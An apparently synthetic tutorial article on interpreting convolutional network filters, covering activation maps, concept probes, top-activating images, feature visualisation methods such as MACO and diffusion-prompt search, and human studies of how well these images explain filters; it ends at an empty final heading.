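# How to find out what a convolutional filter detects, and how to attach concept detectors to a neural network

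## What a convolutional filter computes and what it means to detect a concept

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to recognise what an image shows. The examples are photographs labelled with the right answers, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions of numbers, until its answers mostly match the labels. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced the design in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition by a large margin. The competition required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

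Many of the weights belong to filters, which are small sets of weights that each respond to one local pattern wherever it occurs in the image. A network has hundreds or thousands of filters, and none comes with a description because the training procedure sets the weights. That leaves two practical problems. One is to find out which visual pattern a given filter responds to. The other is to build a separate module that uses the network's internal values to detect whether a concept is present. A concept is a visual property that people can name (a colour, a texture, a part, an object, a scene).

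### From pixels to an activation map

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The network lays the filter over one patch of the grid, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats this until the filter has covered the whole image. The sums form a new grid called the activation map. The example below shows a 3×3 filter for vertical edges passing over an image of a bright bar on a dark background.

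```
image (0 black, 10 white)     filter         activation map

0  0   0   0  0  0            -1  0  1       10  10  -10  -10
0  0   0   0  0  0            -1  0  1       20  20  -20  -20
0  0  10  10  0  0            -1  0  1       30  30  -30  -30
0  0  10  10  0  0                           30  30  -30  -30
0  0  10  10  0  0
0  0  10  10  0  0
```

The first value in the third row of the map comes from the patch covering rows 3 to 5 and columns 1 to 3 of the image. Each row of the patch is 0, 0, 10 and contributes (−1×0) + (0×0) + (1×10) = 10, so the three rows give 30. If a patch is evenly bright, the weights cancel and the sum is zero, however bright the patch is. The filter therefore measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left. It gives large positive values at the bar's left edge and equally large negative values at its right edge. Both get closer to zero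 towards the top of the map, where the bar crosses only some of the patch's rows.

Two operations usually follow. Rectification replaces every negative number with zero, so the right half of this map becomes all zeros and the bar's right edge can't be distinguished from blank background. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which reduces the sixteen numbers to four, with 20 and 0 in the top row and 30 and 0 in the bottom row. The pooled grid still shows a dark-to-bright edge on the left, stronger lower down, but no longer shows its exact position.

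Unlike this filter, a filter in a trained network gets its weights from training, adds a constant to every sum and, in the first layer, has three grids of weights, one each for red, green and blue. Some researchers call a filter a "neuron", as *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) points out, while others call it a "channel" and keep "neuron" for a single position in its map. "Unit" is a looser term that also covers the components of fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones. Each of these components produces one number per image instead of a map.

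### What depth changes

The second layer applies the same operation to the activation maps of the first. Each of its filters has one small grid of weights for each incoming map, and the network adds the results. VGG-16, a much-studied network from 2014 with thirteen convolutional layers, has 64 filters in its first layer, so each filter in its second layer has 64 grids of nine weights, or 576 weights in all. Each filter in the last convolutional layer has 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights.

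The receptive field, the region of the image that can affect one value in a map, also widens with depth. If a layer's filters are *k* positions wide, and neighbouring positions in its input lie *j* pixels apart in the original image, the layer makes the receptive field (*k* − 1) × *j* pixels wider. Each pooling step in VGG-16 doubles *j*, so the receptive field grows faster in later layers. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the widths: 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 in the second, then 14, 40, 92 and 196 at the ends of the four later groups of layers. The input image is 224 pixels wide, so a filter in the last convolutional layer can respond to most of a dog, while one in the first layer can respond to only a few hairs.

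First-layer weights can be displayed as an image because each one multiplies a pixel's value in a known colour channel. Drawn this way, the edge filter above is a dark stripe beside a bright one, which is the pattern it responds to. The AlexNet paper shows the network's 96 first-layer filters like this, each as a tile 11 pixels square. The method fails in deeper layers, where a weight means something like "add 0.4 times map 17", and map 17 is itself the product of earlier filters, rectification and perhaps pooling. These deeper weights have no colours to display, and many different pixel patterns can produce the same input to them.

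We therefore have to discover what deeper filters respond to by observing their behaviour on images. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit Zeiler and Fergus with finding in 2014 that AlexNet's first layers respond to edges and later ones to increasingly complex patterns. In VGG-16, Yu and colleagues found that a layer two-thirds of the way up grouped image patches by texture and simple shape (slanting lines, animal fur, water), whereas the last convolutional layer grouped them by subject, such as cars, insects or dog faces. But the filters most active on the car patches responded to windows, bonnets and wheels, so a filter that is reliably active on pictures of cars may detect a car part rather than whole cars.

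### Three meanings of "this filter detects dogs"

Saying that a filter detects dogs may mean that it is active when dogs are present, that it is active only when dogs are present, or that the network uses it to recognise dogs. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each depends on what counts as "active". A common choice is to count a filter as active when the highest value in its activation map exceeds a threshold.

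The figures below are for an invented filter, with the threshold at 5. The last column gives the network's answer after ablation, which here means setting the filter's output to zero.

| Image | Dog present | Highest activation | Active | Network's answer | Answer after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier on a lawn | yes | 9 | yes | dog | dog |
| Spaniel on a sofa | yes | 8 | yes | dog | dog |
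| Husky in snow | yes | 7 | yes | dog | dog |
| Brown bear | no | 8 | yes | bear | bear |
| Sheepskin rug | no | 9 | yes | rug | rug |
| Red car | no | 0 | no | car | car |

The filter is active on every dog. It is also active on two of the three images without one, so it looks like a fur filter, and ablation changes no answer at all. Without the bear and the rug in the set, nobody would have noticed the fur. (The ablation result is the softer of the two: other filters may carry the same information and make up for the loss.)

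Real measurements show similar gaps. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in one of AlexNet's fully connected layers that looked like a Monarch butterfly detector. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs. But the data held 1,241 Monarch images, so a threshold set at that level missed about 95% of them, and 72 Monarchs gave an activation of exactly zero. They reported that when the threshold was lowered to the point that best separates Monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. This is largely because Monarchs were rare in the full set of 721,536 images. If a unit responds to even a tenth of the other images, those outnumber the Monarchs many times over.

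The pattern seen in AlexNet also appears in newer work. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, proposed labels for the 64 units of a fully connected layer in a scene classifier, then tested each label on images from a Google search. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its images activated the unit, and 32 labels passed. The paper also reports a non-target figure, which it defines loosely but which appears to be the share of images for other labels that activate the same unit. One "skyscraper" unit responded to all of its skyscraper images but had a non-target figure of 66.88%. The "crosswalk" unit had the lowest non-target figure of the 32, at 23.42%, and responded to 81.25% of crosswalk images. If that reading is right, most of the confirmed units are active when their concept is present, but far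 from only then.

According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a common practical rule is that a unit represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify the concept. This requires the unit to respond when the concept is present and not when it is absent. If someone has outlined the dogs in the images, a stricter check is whether the active part of the map falls on the dog. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

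Whether the network uses the filter is a separate question. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it also removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, similarly distinguishes whether an internal state carries information about something, whether it holds that information in a format that later stages could easily read, and whether it affects what the system does. A state can meet the first two conditions without affecting behaviour.

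Two complications apply to all three readings. First, the words "dogs are present" do not specify which property of the image matters. Baker and colleagues describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. On correlation alone, the cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of some texture, all at the same time. Second, a filter can respond to the absence of something. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept when adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. Negative weights are enough to produce this, as in the edge filter above, where bright pixels on the left lower the sum. The paper's example is a classifier that separates Irish setters from similar breeds partly by the absence of the other breeds' snouts. A label that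 lists only what is present would be an incomplete description of such a unit.

### Labelling a filter, or attaching a detector

Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, divide the methods by where they look for a concept. Neuron-level methods begin with a filter and search for the concept that best fits it. Layer-level methods begin with a concept: they collect images that contain it and images that do not, run both sets through the network, and train a classifier on the activations of a whole layer. The network itself stays frozen, with its weights unchanged. In the simplest case, a linear probe, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations,

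*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ,

and reports the concept when *s* passes a threshold. Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the layer's activations, for instance one number for each filter.

A single filter is a weighted combination in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. That is why *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) can treat both filters and weighted combinations as "units", functions that each turn an image into one number. The same questions about hits, false alarms and use therefore apply to detectors.

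Labelling is the right task when the question is about the filters themselves. For example, an engineer may have traced a wrong answer to one filter, or may want to list what a network has learned without deciding beforehand what to look for. Labelling may well fail to produce a usable name, because some filters respond to several unrelated patterns and others respond to nothing that people have a word for.

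Attaching a detector makes sense when the concept is chosen first. For example, someone who wants to know whether a scene classifier's activations register snow in each image doesn't need a single filter that detects it. A detector can use the whole layer, including weak evidence spread over many filters. However, it needs labelled examples, and it can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It also reveals less about the network than its accuracy suggests. Lee and colleagues repeat the standard warning that the detector is trained separately, so it may use a correlation in the activations that the network itself ignores.

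### Whether networks learn human concepts at all

Both tasks assume that a network's internal values correspond at least partly to concepts people already have. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes the usual account, in which early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers combine these into fur, eyes and ears, and the last layers combine those into animals, although nobody programmed the intermediate steps. Some evidence fits this account. In one scene classifier, a concept resembling "airplane" seems to have emerged from training on airfields and hangars. Freiesleben adds that filters learned for one task often work well in another, which would be unlikely if they had captured only the quirks of their first dataset. But he notes that a pattern can be general and reliable without being one that people use.

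Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, object that much of the field assumes networks have human concepts and then looks for them. They dispute, for several reasons, the inference that if people need certain concepts for a task, a network that does the task has the same concepts. Dropout, a training technique that switches units off at random, penalises reliance on individual units and so spreads information across many of them. Removing the unit that supposedly stands for wings in a bird classifier changes the classifier's performance little or not at all. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another, but training doesn't require this of a network. A network can also solve a simple classification task with a shortcut, such as telling huskies from wolves by whether there is snow in the background.

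The arguments from dropout and the removal of units count against concepts in single filters, but a layer could still hold concepts in distributed form. The points about communication and shortcuts cast doubt on whether the network holds human concepts at all. So do adversarial examples, in which a change too faint for people to see switches a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that are not human, and that the evidence that single units represent the human ones is weak.

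One optimistic reply is universality, the idea that sufficiently large networks converge on the same concepts whatever their design. If this is true, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains, the mismatch between human and machine concepts should matter less as networks grow. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues also class universality as one.

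The objection is a bigger problem for labelling than for detectors. Searching a list of words always returns a best match, even if the right description isn't on the list. A match that looks right can also mislead. Räz suggests that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. A plane detector only needs the layer to contain information that separates planes from other things, in a form the classifier can use. The layer can contain this information even if nothing in the network corresponds to the human idea of a plane.

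## Finding or synthesising the images that excite a filter

The simplest way to learn what a filter responds to is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate the filter most. If the pattern is still unclear, or if no suitable collection of images exists, a program can synthesise an image by adjusting its pixels until the filter's activation is high.

### Ranking real images

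The procedure for finding top-activating images has five steps.

1. Choose a probing dataset, which is the collection of images to search.
2. Run every image through the frozen network, resized and normalised exactly as in training, and save the filter's activation map.
3. Reduce each map to one number, usually its maximum or its mean.
4. Rank the images by that number.
5. Crop each of the highest-ranked images to the receptive field of its strongest response.

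Every image produces a map for every filter, so a single run through the dataset serves the whole network.

The dataset is usually the training set, or held-out images from the same source, because these contain the kinds of pattern the filter was trained on. A narrow collection misses some of what a filter responds to, such as the bear and the rug in the case of the invented fur filter.

Step 3 matters more than it may seem to. These are two activation maps from one invented filter:

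```
image A              image B
0  0  0  0           3  2  3  2
0  8  0  0           2  3  2  3
0  0  0  0           3  2  3  2
0  0  0  0           2  3  2  3

maximum  8           maximum  3
mean     0.5         mean     2.5
```

Ranking images by the maximum of a filter's activation map can give a different order from ranking them by the mean. If image A contains one small, clear instance of the pattern and image B has a faint texture across the whole picture, the maximum can rank A first while the mean ranks B first. The maximum therefore suits objects and parts, which may occupy only a corner of a photograph, while the mean favours large or repeated patterns. ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, average each map of their last convolutional layer before classifying, so the rest of the network receives the mean for those filters.

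Cropping requires knowing the size and spacing of the receptive fields, which Yu and colleagues list for VGG-16. In the tenth convolutional layer, the fields are 92 pixels wide and neighbouring fields start 8 pixels apart. Counting from zero, position *i* in the map covers pixels 8*i* − 42 to 8*i* + 49. If the highest value is in row 10 and column 20, the crop runs from row 38 to row 129 and from column 118 to column 209. In the last convolutional layer, the fields cover most of the image, so cropping removes very little.

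Crops can also mislead. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) noticed that two automatic labelling methods that rely on crops scored poorly, and they question whether cropping is sound even in lower layers. A crop may cut away the surroundings that make a patch recognisable, but the whole image is easy to show beside it.

Even a well-chosen crop contains many things besides the pattern that excites the filter. Cadena (2018) notes in *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs* that the top patches sometimes suggest what a unit responds to, but it can be hard to identify what they have in common. Zeiler and Fergus addressed this in 2014 with deconvolution, which projects activations back through the layers to the pixels. At each pooling step, it returns the value to the position that supplied the maximum. The reconstruction keeps the structure that produced the activation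 and drops much of the rest. When Yu and colleagues applied deconvolution to whole layers of VGG-16, the last layer's reconstruction of a mousetrap photograph kept the head of the mouse.

### Averaging the top patches

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, condense the top patches into one picture, which they call the neuron feature. It is a weighted average:

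*NF* = (1/*N*) × (*w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*I*ₙ), where *w*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ / *a*max.

Here *I*ⱼ is a cropped patch, *a*ⱼ is the activation it produces and *a*max is the filter's highest activation on any image. The weighted average includes at most 100 patches, each with an activation of at least 70% of the maximum. The weights therefore lie between 0.7 and 1, so the result is close to a plain average.

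Every patch is centred on the filter's strongest response, so whatever the patches share lines up and stays visible in the average, while backgrounds blur into grey. In VGG-M, which has five convolutional layers, the first two layers gave neuron features of coloured edges, textures, bars and curves. Later layers gave recognisable dog faces, cars and flowers. Other filters gave only a blur because their patches varied too much. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that these filters belong to a distributed code, in which many filters together represent an object. But a filter that responds to wheels from every angle would also give a blur, so a blurred neuron feature isn't evidence that the filter lacks a consistent meaning.

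The same patches also show how narrowly a filter responds. If its *N* top images come from *M* different classes, its class selectivity index is (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − 1), which is 1 when all the images share a class and 0 when no two do. More than half of the filters in VGG-M's fifth layer scored above 0.6 on their top 100 images, which means that each filter's images came from about 40 or fewer of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

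### Looking beyond the strongest responses

A high index can still be badly misleading. The Monarch unit that Gale and colleagues studied would score 0.98 on its top 60 images, but most of the images that activated it less strongly showed something else.

The top images are a tiny and unusual sample. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so a grid of the nine strongest shows 0.018% of them. Extreme activations tend to occur when everything about an image suits the filter, including contrast, size, pose and position. In ordinary use the filter mostly produces moderate activations, and different patterns may cause these. Rafegas and colleagues plotted the ranked activations of many filters and found that some filters' activations stay high across almost all the images plotted, while others' drop steeply after the first few. If the curve is nearly flat, the top nine are an arbitrary selection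 from hundreds of images with similar activations.

The remedy is to sample from the whole range. Divide the interval from zero to the highest activation into bands of equal width, count the images in each band and draw ten at random from each. (With bands of equal count instead, nearly all of them would sit close to zero.) An invented filter might give this result:

| Activation | Images out of 50,000 | What ten random images show |
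|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 40 | long-haired dogs |
| 5 to 8 | 900 | dogs, bears, rugs |
| 2 to 5 | 6,000 | grass, wool, gravel |
| 0 to 2 | 43,060 | no common pattern |

"Long-haired dogs" describes the top row correctly, but those dogs account for only 0.5% of the filter's output. "Fibrous or grainy texture" fits all three upper bands, which account for about 39%. If we take the middle of each band as typical, the 40 dog images contribute 360 units of activation in total, while the 6,000 images of grass, wool and gravel contribute 21,000. Neither label describes the bottom band, whose many weak responses make up the remaining 61%.

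### Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

Real images can't separate a pattern from the things that usually accompany it. If dogs in the dataset always appear on grass, image patches containing them won't show which of the two activates the filter. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this as the main reason for synthesising images. Erhan and colleagues introduced the procedure, activation maximisation, in 2009. The resulting image is called a feature visualisation.

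Synthesising an image begins with an objective *a*(*x*), the activation that the image *x* should maximise. This can be one value in the activation map, in which case only the pixels in its receptive field matter, or the mean of the whole map, which tends to fill the image with repeats of the pattern. Olah and colleagues mostly used the whole map. The objective can also be a weighted combination of filters, such as a linear concept detector. To visualise a class, Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising its raw score than its probability, perhaps because the easiest way to increase a probability is to suppress the other classes.

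The program then starts from random noise and repeats three operations. It runs the image through the frozen network, computes the gradient (how much *a* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter) and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases *a*:

*x* ← *x* + *η* × ∂*a*/∂*x*,

where *η* is the step size. Training uses the same calculus but changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

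The vertical-edge filter from the previous section shows this in miniature. For a single position the gradient is simply the filter's weights. Starting from a uniform grey patch with a step size of 1:

```
start         gradient      after 1 step     after 5 steps
5  5  5       -1  0  1      4  5  6          0  5  10
5  5  5       -1  0  1      4  5  6          0  5  10
5  5  5       -1  0  1      4  5  6          0  5  10

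sum 0                       sum 6            sum 30
```

After five steps the left column is black and the right column is white, which are the limits of the pixel values. The middle column stays grey because its weights are zero. That grey is left over from the starting image and is not evidence of what the filter detects. Larger visualisations contain similar leftovers.

In deeper layers, the program has to recompute the gradient at every step, because rectification and pooling let different signals through as the pixels change. If rectification has set the filter's output to zero, the gradient is zero too and the image never changes, so it is safer to maximise the value before rectification.

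### Why the result looks like noise, and three remedies

Without any constraint, this procedure produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite a deep filter. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in activation. Adversarial examples work in much the same way. Olah and colleagues say the cause isn't fully understood, but they point to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which create chequerboard patterns in the gradient.

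A frequency penalty acts directly on the fine patterns. The program maximises *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *R* measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, because these are abrupt changes between pixels. A bilateral filter reduces this damage by smoothing within regions while preserving their boundaries.

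Random transformations shift, rotate and rescale the image by small amounts before each step. A pattern that excites the filter only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after a one-pixel shift, but a drawing of an eye still excites the filter. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

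Fourier parameterisation treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to pixel-sized stripes, and the program adjusts these waves instead of the pixels. Photographs hold most of their energy in the broad waves, so the program scales the waves to match, which makes the broad ones change quickly and the fine ones slowly. Olah and colleagues also separated the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. These changes don't alter which image has the highest activation, but they change the path the search takes, so stopping after a fixed number of steps gives a different image. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards more natural results. Their published images took 2,560 steps each and combined the Fourier method with the random transformations.

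A stronger constraint is to search only among the outputs of an image generator. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which details come from the filter and which from the generator.

### MACO

The Fourier recipe worked on networks from around 2014, such as GoogLeNet and VGG. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it fails on newer ones, however many transformations one adds. They synthesised images for every ImageNet class with a vision transformer, which is based on attention instead of convolution, and averaged the strengths of the waves. The images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They didn't see this with VGG. They suggest that scaling the waves only slows the fine patterns down, and that these eventually appear anyway in very deep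 models.

Their method, MACO, removes the possibility altogether. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. MACO measures the average magnitude *r* of every wave over a set of natural images and keeps it fixed. Only the phases *φ* can change:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* e^(*iφ*)),

where *F*⁻¹ adds the waves back together into an image. The program can move the fine waves around but can't strengthen them. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to adjust and removes the need to tune *λ*. The choice of phase rests on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by the phase of the waves. Two random transformations remain: a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average, and a little added noise. A run takes 256 steps.

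MACO also produces a map of which parts of the image influence the activation. It averages the pixel gradients computed during optimisation and uses the result as a transparency mask, so areas with little influence fade out.

Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers recognised the intended classes in the synthesised images. VGG-16 assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, compared with 20% of those made with the older Fourier method. The test covers only class scores. For filters in hidden layers, the paper gives examples but no measurements.

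Making a synthesised image look more natural can reduce how strongly it excites a unit. When Fel and colleagues removed the mask, the crops and the noise, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but a standard measure of distance from real photographs worsened from 211 to 324.5. The image that excites a unit most is therefore not the most natural one, and the image chosen to represent a filter depends on how much realism one requires. Fel and colleagues also concede that an image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature.

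### Optimising the prompt of an image generator

Recent methods use a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a realistic picture guided by a text prompt. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) search for the prompt that makes the generator produce images with a high activation. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, the generator produces an image from them, and the frozen classifier computes the activation. The gradient runs back through all three to the prompt. The adjustable part of the prompt is a vector that need not correspond to any word. Each step uses fresh noise so that the vector can still produce varied pictures instead of fitting a single one. A fixed opening such as "a texture of" restricts the search to one kind of property.

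For the class "bee" in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the method produced flowers. An earlier method, whose generator could draw only what resembled its own training photographs, produced bees. For "dog sled", the newer method produced dogs, snow and trees, but no sled. The bee result shows that flowers are enough to raise the bee score, though a bee might raise it further. Pennisi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the flowers are a sign of bias. From some random starting points, the search gets stuck and produces unclear images.

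A vector that matches no word can't be read, so *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills the blanks in a template such as "a picture of a …", and the program adjusts a vector that influences BERT's choices. In early trials the gradient that reached this vector was too weak to guide the search, so *DEXTER* adds a second target, which pulls BERT towards the words that have given the best average activation so far. With this target and several blanks, an average of 75 out of 100 images per class activated the intended class, against 44 with a single blank. The experiments on features in the classifier's penultimate layer used only a single blank, with 2,000 steps, so those results may understate what the method can do.

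*DiG-IN* (2023) steers the diffusion process directly by the activation instead of searching for a prompt. It argues that finding the right prompt is as hard as answering the original question. *LINE* has a language model propose words and keeps those whose generated images give the highest activation, so it needs no gradient.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the three prompt-based methods on the same ResNet-50. DiffExplainer often reached the highest activations, though with visual artefacts, and *LINE* reached higher activations than DEXTER on average. That ResNet-50 had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which also makes noisy visualisations less common, so the pictures may be worse for an ordinary network. They also found that each generator adds its own style, with the newer ones giving pictures a cinematic look unrelated to the filter.

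### What each kind of image can show, and what it costs

| Method | Can show | Cannot show | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating patches | real inputs with the strongest responses | typical responses, or which part of a patch matters | one pass through the dataset for all filters |
| Sampling across the range | how the content changes from weak to strong responses | patterns missing from the dataset | no further passes, but more images to inspect |
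| Neuron feature | the shape and colour that top patches share | patterns that vary in form or pose | an average of up to 100 patches |
| Activation maximisation with Fourier parameterisation | a pattern that is enough to excite the filter | weaker responses, or whether such a pattern occurs in real images | 2,560 steps per image |
| MACO | the same, also in newer and deeper networks | patterns whose wave strengths are unlike a photograph's | 256 steps per image |
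| Prompt optimisation | recognisable objects and scenes that excite the filter | anything the generator can't draw | about 10 minutes per class for DEXTER on three H100 processors |

For a whole layer, ranking existing images takes much less compute than synthesising new ones. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 filters, and one pass through 50,000 images is enough to rank the images for every filter. Synthesising one image per filter takes about 1.3 million steps with the Fourier method and 131,000 with MACO, and each step requires both a forward and a backward pass. DEXTER takes ten minutes per filter, so it would need about three and a half days for the layer.

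It makes sense, then, to rank and sample real images first and synthesise images only for filters that remain unclear. Synthesised images also need checking against real ones. For one filter in GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues synthesised an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the filter detected the top of a dog's head. Further synthesised images without eyes, and real images from the dataset, suggested fur texture instead. One of the real images that activated the filter showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

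## How well these images tell people what a filter does

Even clear images may lead an engineer to describe a filter incorrectly. To find out how often people draw the right conclusion, researchers ask them to predict a filter's responses. A participant studies reference images that strongly activate the filter, then picks which of two new images activates it more. Someone who learns nothing from the references will be right about half the time.

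### Predicting which photograph activates the filter

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first such experiment on hidden layers. They tested filters from many layers of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). The references were either ImageNet photographs or feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method. Up to nine showed what activates the filter most, and up to nine more showed what activates it least. The two new images were always photographs, one from each extreme of the filter's activation range.

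Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references, 82% with feature visualisations, and close to 50% with no references. When they were right, they answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with feature visualisations, and they were more often highly confident. Feature visualisations therefore give people some information about a filter, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a baseline, give more.

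A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking. Participants who already knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. With a single reference image, accuracy was only 73% for a photograph and 65% for a visualisation, which matters because many publications print just one visualisation per filter. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published examples flatter the method. Filters chosen for being easy to interpret gave slightly higher scores than random ones, but the difference wasn't significant. (With ten participants, a modest difference could easily go unnoticed.)

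Photographs may have an advantage here because participants could match them to test images that were also photographs. It is still reasonable to test people on photographs, because the network processes photographs when it is in use.

### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the main argument for feature visualisations, which is that they separate a pattern from whatever usually accompanies it. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet filter and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square painted over in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated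 the filter more. If a filter responds to dogs' eyes, for instance, covering the eyes should reduce the activation much more than covering the ears.

Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference:

- feature visualisations
- photographs
- a mixture of the two
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that matters most
- nothing at all

The group with visualisations scored 67% or 68% (the paper gives both figures). The three groups with other references scored between 66% and 67%, and the group with no references scored 60%. So there was no sign of the expected advantage over other references.

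These images may still differ in how informative they are. The task itself may limit how well anyone can score, perhaps because one square often covers several things at once, and that would hide real differences between the references. Two of the researchers took the test and scored in the same range as the crowd workers. Blurring everything except the crucial patch didn't improve scores, although it showed participants where to look.

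### Newer and larger networks

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network with 89 million. Two of the others were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. They tested 767 randomly chosen units in total. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

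With photographs as references, people were about 80% accurate for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were somewhat harder. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately didn't have more predictable units. Feature visualisations again helped less than photographs. They helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but still far less than photographs did. Depth made little difference, except in the two networks trained on 400 million images, where people found later layers easier.

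These results all come from the easiest possible pairs, in which one photograph activates the unit about as strongly as any in the dataset and the other about as weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the ResNets with less extreme pairs but the same references. Even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do, accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to 50% when they were visualisations. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which were tested only with photographs as references. The units that people predicted well on the easiest pairs were not reliably the ones they predicted well on harder pairs.

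Zimmermann and colleagues found a single smooth distribution of activations, with no separate peak at the top. This makes it less likely that a unit's strongest responses come from a different pattern than its moderate ones, but doesn't rule it out, since two patterns can produce overlapping activations. If the patterns did differ, the references would be useless for the harder pairs, and labels based on a filter's top images would not describe its moderate responses.

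### The MACO study

Fel and colleagues tested their method, MACO, with a version of the occlusion task. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The remaining 174 were in four groups, which saw MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, images made with the older Fourier method, or no reference images. All the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a known class, such as "broccoli" or "llama". Each participant answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in each of three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer).

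In a pilot with 42 people, even participants without any references were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background. In the main study, that square therefore covered a different object or another part of the same object.

Fel and colleagues give their results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Compared with no references, MACO images multiplied the odds by about 2.5 without the mask and by about 2 with it. If the group without references had scored 60%, this would correspond to 79% and 75%. Both kinds of MACO image also did significantly better than the older Fourier images, which were not significantly better than no references. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that the mask helps people.

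The study is good evidence that MACO improves on the older method for class scores, but it can't show that MACO images are as useful as photographs, because no group saw photographs. It also doesn't cover hidden filters. Someone who recognises broccoli in the references can pick the image where the broccoli is still visible, but a filter in a middle layer may respond to something with no familiar name. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks where the older method fails, but their comparison of the methods pools all three networks, including the relatively old VGG-16, and participants found the transformer hardest to predict.

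### How to read these scores

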